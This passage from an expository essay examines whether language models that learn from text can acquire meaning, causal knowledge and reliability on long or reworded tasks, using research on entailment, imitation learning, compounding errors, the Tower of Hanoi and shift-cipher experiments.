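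Sutton still holds this view. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he presented OaK, a design for an agent that sets itself problems and learns throughout its life (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He said he could not show large examples because networks still can't reliably learn new things without losing old ones. So nobody can yet compare his alternative with language models at scale.

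### What writing reveals and what it leaves out

Sutton is right that a language model learns about the world through what people write, but what people write depends on the world, and this leaves patterns that a learner can use. Suppose a corpus mentions the straight-line distances between many pairs of 50 towns. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A model could store every distance it reads, but that wouldn't help it with a pair nobody wrote about. A map needs only two coordinates for each town, or 100 numbers, and it gives every distance, including the missing ones. So a network that came to work like a map would predict new sentences about these distances better than one that stored a list, though training isn't guaranteed to produce such a network.

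This works because many writers describe the same towns. If one writer gets a distance wrong, it won't fit with the distances the others give. Errors that everyone shares are harder to detect, and so are facts that everyone leaves out.

People tend to leave out what is obvious when they write, a habit researchers call reporting bias. Bender and Koller use the example of four-legged dogs to show how this means the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Hardly anyone writes "a four-legged dog", because nearly all dogs have four legs, but people do mention it when a dog has three. A learner who counted these phrases would conclude that dogs usually have three legs. More text wouldn't help, because the people writing it would have the same habit.

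A better learner could still work out how many legs a dog has from other sentences. A report that a dog lost a leg and now manages on three implies that it once had four. Reporting bias does more damage when people neither state a fact nor write anything that implies it, such as how hard you have to pull to open a particular fridge. What counts as obvious also depends on who is writing. Bender and colleagues note that internet text overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, so it probably leaves out what they take for granted and includes what strikes them as odd.

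### Assertions and entailment

William Merrill and several colleagues formalised the question mathematically, starting from a weak point in the Java test. Programmers write unit tests, short checks such as "assert square(7) == 49" that put an expression next to its value. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could pick up something about Java from these tests, but say that the developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. That seems unnecessary, because a model that correctly predicts what follows "assert square(7) ==" has a lower loss than one that doesn't, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

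*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that gets more help than any real corpus could give. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and an oracle (an imaginary helper that is never wrong) tells it whether the two have the same value in that context. The learner must represent each expression so that a second program, without access to the oracle, can tell which expressions are equal.

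The learner can always do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. In arithmetic, for example, 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the target, and stores the position of the first match. Two expressions therefore get the same position exactly when they have the same value, as 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 do.

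The method fails for some languages in which a name can have different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs check whether a whole number *n* is less than a constant *M*. Each language has its own value for *M*, and in one of them *M* is infinite. If a learner tests every *n* up to a million and finds that each is less than *M*, then *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the next test would fail. The same ambiguity remains after any finite number of tests, so no learner can stop testing and be right about every language in the family.

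This is a real limit, but a person who could ask only these questions would face it too. Merrill and colleagues don't make strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. Their positive result is also weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it may seem, because the learner could discover that 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 name the same thing without any idea of what a number is.

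Ordinary sentences rarely state that two expressions are equal, so the next result uses entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that this relation could be extracted from a model with perfect probabilities, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote its training text.

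The simplest assumption is that writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Take a language with only the two cat sentences, in which every text is two sentences long. Half the writers think John has one cat, so they write "at least one" twice. The other half think he has two cats and pick either sentence each time. The texts then have these probabilities:

- "at least two", then "at least two": 1/8
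- "at least two", then "at least one": 1/8
- "at least one", then "at least two": 1/8
- "at least one", then "at least one": 5/8

Merrill and colleagues prove that one sentence entails another exactly when a writer who has just written the first is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. For example, after writing that there are at least two cats, a writer is as likely to add that there is at least one as to repeat the sentence. After writing that there is at least one cat, the writer is five times as likely to repeat the sentence as to add that there are at least two. Someone who had never seen a cat could therefore work out the entailment from these frequencies.

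Of course, nobody writes like this. A better assumption, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, is that people try to be informative and brief. For writers who balance these two aims in a particular way, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The right side compares saying *y* twice with saying it once and stopping. Repeating yourself adds no information, so this ratio shows how often people write *y* when it is pointless. If *y* is equally rare after *x*, then *y* is pointless there too, because *x* has already implied it.

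Merrill and colleagues estimate that checking this by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences, ten million times as many. For anything longer than a few words, the probabilities therefore have to come from a model that generalises, and in 2022 the researchers doubted that existing models generalised well enough.

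*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried a test of this kind on real models. It detected entailment well above chance across many models and datasets, though far from perfectly. The theory assumes that people avoid sentences that add nothing, so an entailed sentence should be comparatively unlikely to come next. Instead, a high probability indicated entailment, probably because people often repeat themselves when they explain or sum up. So the models had learned something about how sentences relate to one another, but the theorem's assumption about how people write was wrong.

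### Meaning as a place in a web

Entailment relates sentences to sentences, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't mean O had learned what "coconut" refers to. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that this matters less than it seems, because the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role in relation to other concepts. Much of what a person knows about "postage", for instance, is how it relates to letters, payment and distance. If they are right, you can tell whether a model has meanings only by looking at how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or training objective.

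Critics object that a word's role doesn't determine what it refers to. For example, swapping east and west on the map of the 50 towns leaves every distance the same, so someone who knows only the distances can't tell which version is right. Adding sentences doesn't necessarily help, because "The sun rises in the east" is also true on the flipped map if the sun's path is flipped too. To find out which map is right, someone has to stand in one of the towns and watch the sun rise.

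But the flipped map gives the right answer to every question about distance. A chatbot that used it would never make a mistake in conversation, though a robot that used it to drive would set off the wrong way. So whether missing reference makes a system unreliable depends on what the system does. If a program only takes in and returns text, the part of meaning that a word's role leaves open may never affect its answers.

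A word's role in text can also determine more of its meaning than critics expect. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. Such a program has to line up the two languages by the patterns within each. Bender and Koller admit that if these programs matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is consistent, but it means that success at another language task would not count against their conclusion.

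Another answer to the critics is that people often refer to things they can't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he was still talking about elms when he said "elm", because he got the word from a community in which some people can tell them apart. Language models get their words from the same community. A critic can reply that Putnam intended to use the word as the experts do and could have asked one of them, and that it is doubtful whether a base model intends anything.

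### Cause and effect

A falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Records of pressure and weather can't show this by themselves. Someone has to push the needle and see what happens, and a model can't run such experiments during pretraining. This objection is more specific than the claim that a model's words lack reference, and it bears directly on reliability because theorems link good performance under changed conditions to knowledge of causes.

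Matej Zečević and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models talk about causes without being causal models. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained statements of causal facts, and the model learned how those statements correlate. For example, a physics book may say that a barometer doesn't cause storms. The model can then repeat a conclusion that others reached by experiment, as most people do when they say that smoking causes cancer.

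Text is a richer source of causal information than a table of weather records, because people write down what happened when they interfered with things. The hard case is a system that nobody has written about, since a model that can only repeat causal facts would have none to repeat.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied this case in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert that experimented on an unfamiliar system to find out what affects what, then used its findings to reach a goal. The agent did no experiments during training, but when it was later allowed to act on new systems, it experimented and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. The researchers also found that a language model with only pretraining could learn such a strategy from a few examples in its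 prompt, as long as the examples included explanations.

The agent had learned by imitation how to find things out, which is useful even where the recorded answers don't apply. This weakens Sutton's contrast between mimicking people and figuring out what to do, since people often figure things out in writing, as in lab notebooks and programmers' discussions of bugs. But Lampinen's agent learned from clean recordings of good experiments, which make up a small part of the web. It also needed to be able to act on the new system, which a bare language model that returns one answer can't do.

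### Images, conversation and tools

Developers now train most chatbots on captioned pictures as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn meaning from such material to the extent that the material contains what speakers intended. With enough labelled photos, O could pick out the coconut. The question about jumping dogs is now an ordinary question for a chatbot.

Interaction may matter more than pictures, though. Bender and Koller cite a finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, although television often shows things while people talk about them. In other experiments, infants who played with a Mandarin speaker learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but infants who were given a recording did not. It seems to help children when somebody attends to the same thing they do and responds. This evidence is about children,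 and it doesn't rule out other ways of learning. Chatbots do get a limited form of this interaction in preference training, since a person's judgment of an answer gives some information about what the person wanted. Bender and Koller also mention records of whether a conversation succeeded as a possible source of grounding.

Tools make a larger difference to the Java test and to Sutton's complaint. A chatbot with access to a computer can run a program and read the output. In Merrill's puzzle, it could have the computer print *M* instead of comparing *M* with one number after another. The output still arrives as tokens, but it depends on what the program did rather than on what text would plausibly come next, so it can show within the same conversation that the model's prediction was wrong.

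What the model finds out this way usually lasts only as long as the conversation, because its parameters stay fixed unless the developer trains it further on the results. Patel agrees with Sutton that this is a basic gap. A chatbot also has to decide to use the tool. If it answers from memory that a program prints 12 instead of running the program, its answer rests on text alone.

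## Does fragility follow from imitation?

A model that learns only from text might still answer correctly nearly all the time, so critics who expect it to fail on unfamiliar cases need a further argument. Some point out that a model's answers change with the wording of a question, and others that small mistakes build up over a long task.

### The argument from rewording

Suppose a user tells a model that a cup is on a tray and the tray is in the kitchen, and asks where the cup will be after Ana carries the tray into the garden. The model answers that it will be in the garden. The user then describes the same scene as a kitchen containing a tray that has a cup on it, and the model answers that the cup will still be in the kitchen. A critic can argue from this as follows:

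1. Whoever understands a sentence represents the situation it describes.
2. That representation supports the same conclusions however the sentence words the situation.
3. The model's conclusions change when the wording changes and the situation doesn't.
4. So the model doesn't reach its conclusions by representing the situation.
5. So it draws on recorded cases that resemble the wording.

Premise 1 is about what understanding is, so no experiment on a model could refute it. Beckmann and Queloz would accept something like it, but a philosopher who ties understanding to answerability doesn't have to.

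As a claim about people, Premise 2 is empirical, though it too sounds like a definition, and people don't fully satisfy it. For example, doctors are more willing to recommend an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive the first month than when they hear that 10 percent die, but nobody infers from this that doctors can't represent an operation.

Premise 3 is empirical and a matter of degree. Experiments measure how often a model's answers change when problems are reworded, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

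The step to line 4 is weak because a model may represent the situation but use that representation unreliably. To answer the question about the cup, it has to form a representation of the scene from the words, update it for the tray's movement, and put the result into words. If an unusual word order sometimes makes it place the cup beside the tray instead of on it, its answers will change with the wording even though it represents a situation every time, sometimes the wrong one.

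The argument is stronger if accuracy falls to chance on the new wording, but still not conclusive. A pharmacist who can't read a doctor's handwriting can only guess at what the note prescribes, but that doesn't show that she handles printed prescriptions by matching them to old ones. Premise 3 establishes only that when two answers conflict, a correct representation of the scene didn't determine both of them. This is a problem for anyone relying on the answers, but it leaves open what happened inside the model.

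The step to line 5 has another gap, because representing the scene and relying on recorded cases are not the only options. A model could also apply a general rule that works for most word orders, or use different mechanisms on different occasions.

### Systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They attacked the theory that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Today's language models descend from such networks.

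Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known observation is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind can rearrange those parts.

Structure of this kind also supports inference. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" entails "Mary went to the store", which is one of its parts. A machine that responds to the form "A and B" can therefore infer B, whatever A and B are. This doesn't work for every "and" in English. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a flag that is red, white and blue is not a blue flag.

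On their account, an associative network moves from "A and B" to "A" because the two have occurred together in its training. So nothing guarantees that a network which makes the inference about John and Mary will also make it about two people who did not appear in its training. This resembles the complaint that language models rely on frequency in the training data where they should rely on structure.

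But the argument was about people. It goes from the fact that human thought is systematic to the conclusion that the mind can't be a merely associative network. To reach a conclusion about language models, a critic has to go from the fact that they are networks to the conclusion that their abilities won't be systematic. That requires showing that training can't produce systematic abilities, not just that association doesn't guarantee them.

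Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the original argument wrongly assumes that networks do without structured representations, and pointed to many attempts to build networks that have them. *Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma that defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can use in reply. A network that can't explain systematic thought fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn already held. The dilemma matters less to someone who wants correct answers than to someone who wants a new theory of the mind, because a network that implemented a language of thought would still give correct answers.

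*Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* calls the claim that classical structure best explains systematicity an invalid inference to the best explanation. The argument from rewording has the same problem at line 5, which gives one explanation of the changed answers without ruling out the others.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also make an argument that their opponents can use. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. Some of their opponents took this as evidence that people don't have a general mastery of grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people do have it, but that limits on memory and attention interfere with its use. Their evidence is that people often do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper.

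A defender of language models can ask that they be judged the same way. If a model fails on a reworded question but succeeds when it writes out its steps, the first failure may reflect a lack of working space rather than a lack of ability. But the defender needs evidence of this kind for each failure, because otherwise the claim that the model has the ability would be compatible with any number of wrong answers.

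### What the training objective leaves open

A training objective doesn't determine the mechanism a model uses to meet it. So learning by predicting recorded text doesn't imply that a model can only recombine that text. Some critics argue that it does, without drawing on the wording experiments.

There are 10,000 (100 × 100) sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. If a corpus contains 9,000 of them, all correct, a table that stores those 9,000 predicts every answer in the corpus perfectly, with a loss of zero. So does a procedure that adds the units, carries if necessary and adds the tens. The table has no answers for the other 1,000 sums, but the procedure gets them all right.

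The loss is the same whether a network memorizes the table of sums or learns to add, so something else determines which it does. A network too small to hold 9,000 separate answers can't memorize the table. A large one might do either, or store some sums and calculate others. Knowing that a network learned from recorded sums doesn't help predict what it will do with 58 + 67 if the corpus left that one out.

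This reply only removes an argument for fragility. It gives no reason to think a particular model has learned the procedure, and a model with the table instead would be fragile. A further question is whether some kinds of performance are so demanding that only certain mechanisms could produce them.

### What doing well under change requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of distribution shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the system from the agent's decisions alone. Regret is the difference between how well the agent does on average and how well the best possible decision-maker would do. The paper treats a distribution shift as an intervention, in which something from outside changes part of the system, as when a person pushes down the needle of a barometer.

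It may seem odd that decisions could reveal so much. Imagine a skipper who decides each morning whether to sail. A day at sea is worth 1 in good weather and −1 in a storm, and a day in port is worth 0, so he should sail when the chance of a storm is below one half. One day he has no barometer, and he learns that somebody will force a storm with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of a storm is *s*, the total chance is

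*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

An observer offers him different values of *q* and finds that he stops sailing at *q* = 0.375. The total must be one half at that point, so 0.375 + 0.625*s* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. The skipper has never mentioned the weather, but his decisions imply that storms come on one day in five.

Other shifts reveal what causes what. If the skipper hears that a prankster has pushed the needle down, he should ignore it, because the needle doesn't cause storms. A skipper who had only learned that low needles and storms go together would stay in port unnecessarily. In their proof, Richens and Everitt find the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes, and calculate the probabilities and causal links from them. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent, but for an agent with a small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may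 not show up. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that its payoff depends on, just as sailing doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the world behaves, so one fixed choice can't be right everywhere.
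- The agent does well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, on every variable that influences the payoff, when it knows which shift has happened.

Richens and Everitt say that the assumption about the agent's decision mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, drops this assumption. The requirement that the agent succeed under so many shifts is harder to relax. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that succeeds under fewer shifts would have some causal knowledge, though not the whole model.

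The theorems apply however the agent learned, so an imitator that passed all these tests would need a causal model too. They also imply that a language model without an approximate causal model of some subject must do badly under at least some shifts in that subject, which gives critics a better argument than the one from rewording. Critics still have to show that text can't supply that causal model.

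That is most plausible for subjects in which nobody has run the experiment or written about it. For those subjects, as with the barometer and the storm, records of what occurs together don't establish what causes what, and the theorems imply that a model trained only on such records can't be prepared for every shift. Richens and Everitt warn that training across many settings gives an agent an incentive to learn causes, but the training data may still be insufficient for learning them.

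### Agents with long goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent needs if the world stays the same but its goals vary. Their agent can see the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change and in which it can always get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence. On each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability *P* of every outcome of every action, with an error of no more than

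√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it half the time and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps.

In the proof, an observer extracts these numbers by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot that pushes the door 100 times could choose between having it open at most 40 times and having it open more than 40 times. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. The observer raises the number from 40 until the robot switches goals, and the number at which it switches shows how often it expects the door to open.

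Richens and colleagues prove that this can't work for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Even a perfect agent of that sort may reveal nothing about the probabilities, and it doesn't need to have learned them. This makes it hard to apply the theorem to base models, because pretraining scores one token at a time and gives the model no goals to reach in an environment. A chatbot trained to finish long programming jobs fits better, although it doesn't see the whole state of its environment, and nobody has shown that it succeeds across the required range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

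An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if its choices encode the information. It need not consult the model when it acts. Richens and colleagues add that an agent could have learned a world model and still do badly because it plans badly. In their experiment, which used a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents failed completely on some goals of every length, yet the probabilities recovered from their choices were accurate on average.

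The argument from rewording does not account for this possibility. Those agents had complete failures despite having a fairly accurate model of their world, so an observer who saw only the failures would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Small mistakes on long tasks

A different argument ignores the inside of the model. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

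0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and its chance of completing 500 is below 0.01. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued along these lines at a debate at New York University in March 2023. One of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that each new token depends on the ones before it).

Nothing in this calculation is specific to imitation. A bank clerk who made a mistake in one of every hundred entries and never checked them would do no better. An older result about robots and games does depend on imitation, and it can imply even worse performance.

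In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, including one that learned to drive in a racing game. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of what to do at the edge. When the program steers slightly wrong, its own mistake causes a distribution shift, putting it in a position unlike those it trained on, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

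To work out how much this can hurt performance, suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let *e* be the imitator's average error rate per step in the situations the expert encounters.

- Until the imitator first departs from the expert, it is in a situation the expert would also be in. So the chance that its first departure comes at a given step is no more than its error rate at that step.
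- The error rates at the *T* steps average *e*, so they add up to *Te*. The chance of departing at all is therefore at most *Te*.
- After departing, the imitator may do everything wrong, which adds at most 1 for each of at most *T* steps.

The expected extra cost is at most *Te* × *T*, or *eT*², because the first mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps.

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. That is every step of a 100-step task, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values. An imitator can perform this badly. One that always takes the wrong exit from the car park, but would otherwise drive exactly like the expert, makes one error in 100 steps and may still be on the wrong road for all 100.

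LeCun's figure of 0.37 is the share of runs that contain no error. It doesn't measure how much damage errors do in the other 63 percent. A run that goes wrong at step 2 and one that goes wrong at step 99 both count as failures.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that is closer to language. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. When it always receives the correct previous item, it makes one mistake in 100. When it reads its own output instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100. A program that copies its last symbol and occasionally flips it would behave like this, because after a flip it keeps copying the wrong symbol until it flips it back.

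### Recovering from mistakes

These calculations give high costs because they assume a mistake can spoil everything after it. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for cases in which mistakes are easier to repair. If the expert could take over after any mistake and finish at an extra cost of at most *u*, the imitator's extra cost is at most *uTe*. When *u* is 2, the earlier numbers give 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 instead of 100.

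For this bound, *e* has to be the error rate in the situations that the imitator gets into, including those at the edge of the track. Ross and colleagues therefore let the program drive, ask the expert what he would have done in each position it reached, add his answers to the training data and train again. Pretraining has no such stage, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the web how they would continue a model's flawed proof. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does train a model on its own text, including its mistakes, so it can reward the model for recovering from them.

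In some ways, a deviation also does less damage in text than on a racetrack. Many different tokens can continue a correct answer, so departing from what a person wrote is often harmless. A writer can notice a slip in the third line of a calculation and correct it in the fifth, and the web contains many examples of this. If a model corrected nine in ten of its errors, the rate of lasting errors would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one would rise from 0.37 to about 0.90.

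Other mistakes in text resemble leaving the track. If a model misreads a contract in its first paragraph and never rereads it, everything it writes afterwards may be consistent but wrong. Whether errors compound therefore depends on whether the model checks for them and has information that would reveal them.

### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that an imitator need not do worse on longer tasks, even without an expert to correct it. The older analysis counts wrong actions, whereas they analyse an imitator that minimises the logarithmic loss, the loss developers also use in pretraining.

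Each step of a recording adds −ln *p* to this loss, so the total is −ln of the probability that the imitator would reproduce the expert's whole sequence of actions. An imitator that gives each of 100 actions a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of about 1 and a 0.37 chance of reproducing the whole sequence. To reduce the loss further, the imitator has to become more reliable over the entire sequence.

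They prove that with enough recordings, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run becomes small, however many steps the run has. This removes one *T* from the old bound. The other disappears if the total value of the task is fixed, as when a proof earns one point whether it takes ten lines or a thousand. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's expected loss is then at most

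8*R* ln(2*N*/*d*) / *n*

where *R* is the most the task can be worth, *N* is the number of strategies the learner chooses among, *n* is the number of recordings, and *d* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *R* = 1, a million strategies, 14,000 recordings and *d* = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.01. *T* doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds for 10 steps and for 10,000.

The result also requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, rather than learn a separate rule for each one. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's strategy. When Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the performance gap between the imitator and the expert hardly grew with the length of the task.

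In a third test, where a network had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, which gives the learner more to learn. The penalty can also return in full when the learner can't represent the expert's strategy.

That may well be the usual case with human text. A doctor writes "we decided to operate" partly because of how the patient looked, and if she never describes this, no strategy based only on the text can match hers. Human writers also vary, as in the example of the cup that broke or bounced. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary, halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step has its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with *T*².

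So, under the theory, imitators can be reliable or unreliable over long tasks. The theory also covers only tasks like those in the recordings. An imitator could meet every condition and still fail when someone rewords the question, so the theory is a poor reply to the argument from rewording.

### Models that read their own mistakes

LeCun's calculation assumes a constant error rate, which can be tested. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total after both is 7.

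Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching its fifteenth turn without a mistake. The models also became less accurate as they went on. This decline wasn't just one early mistake carried forward, because the researchers scored each addition separately. A model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total got credit for that turn.

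To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the conversation with correct ones, or with wrong ones at a chosen rate, and then tested it on turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were close to perfect, so the length of the conversation wasn't their main problem. They made more errors when the history contained more wrong answers. Unlike the trouble with length, this effect did not go away in larger models.

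Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to produce likely continuations. A page of arithmetic full of mistakes probably continues with more mistakes, and a good predictor of text should reproduce that. If they are right, imitation directly causes this fragility. The model can do the sum, as its answers after an error-free history show, but it does worse after a history of mistakes because the earlier answers look like the work of someone who can't do it.

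The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely ones. Or they may have ignored the earlier answers, since their written reasoning didn't mention them. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed the history from their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training contributed.

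Models could add far more numbers in a single turn when they wrote out the steps. Even the largest models failed beyond about six numbers if they didn't. When they did, the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time was 120 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps.

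Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. This is 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the manageable task ten times as long. Even with all the formula's pessimistic assumptions, the limit rises as models improve, and measured task lengths have grown quickly.

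### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small towers but failed completely on large ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the models' apparent reasoning was partly an illusion.

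A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a player knows the method perfectly and makes each move correctly with probability 0.999. The chance of a flawless solution is about 88 percent for 7 disks (127 moves), 36 percent for 10 disks (1,023 moves) and under 2 percent for 12 disks (4,095 moves). On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the player's knowledge of the method and accuracy per move stay the same.

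Sinha and colleagues noted that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and concluded that the models knew what to do but couldn't keep doing it without making a mistake. Other critics objected that the solutions for the largest towers were longer than a model could write in one answer. In a comment, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan described the failure as an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning.

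These objections undermine the inference that a model that fails the Tower of Hanoi can't reason, but the failures still matter. Someone who needs 1,023 correct moves isn't helped by a model that has the right plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. A player who understood the puzzle could also check the position from time to time, and would easily see if a large disk were on a small one.

The many correct moves at the start are also weaker evidence than they seem. To move ten disks, a player first has to move the top seven out of the way, so the solution for ten disks begins with the solution for seven, apart from the names of the pegs. A model that had memorised the seven-disk solution could therefore make 127 correct moves on a ten-disk tower without knowing the general method. Starting the model from an arbitrary position in the middle of the puzzle would be a better test, because a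 memorised opening wouldn't help.

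## What happens when a familiar problem is changed?

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a method or only memorized answers by changing a problem so that the same method still solves it. Several groups have done this since 2023, and most found that models did worse on the unfamiliar version. But the models made different kinds of mistakes, and on some of the tests newer models no longer do worse.

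### Ciphers with unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode the message, a person moves every letter back 13 places, and the procedure is the same whether or not the message makes sense.

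OpenAI's GPT-4 was much worse at decoding sentences when their words were in an unlikely order. In 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, compared three sets of coded sentences. The first set contained likely sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, the researchers swapped in words that made the sentences improbable but still grammatical, such as one about dogs climbing a jungle. For the third, they shuffled the second set's words, except the first and last, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't change the letters in a sentence, so it makes no extra work for a person decoding by hand.

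Other tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it wasn't. When it had to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy ranged from 83 percent on likely answers to 2 percent on unlikely ones.

### Why the likely answer wins

McCoy and colleagues derived this effect from the way developers train the models. Bayes' rule shows how a model's knowledge of which text is probable can interfere with decoding:

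P(answer | code) = P(code | answer) × P(answer) / P(code)

P(answer) is the prior, the probability of the sentence before anyone looks at the code. P(code | answer) is the likelihood, which measures how well the coded letters fit that sentence. P(code) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so the prior makes no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly 0, so some wrong sentences remain possible, and the model gives more weight to the ones that are common in text.

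One of GPT-4's mistakes illustrates this. The coded sentence said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote that they were "changed". In code, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the two differ by one letter. Suppose a model's reading of that letter gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.95 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.05, and that "changed" is 50 times as probable in such a sentence. The odds in favour of the wrong word are

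(0.05 × 50) / (0.95 × 1) ≈ 2.6

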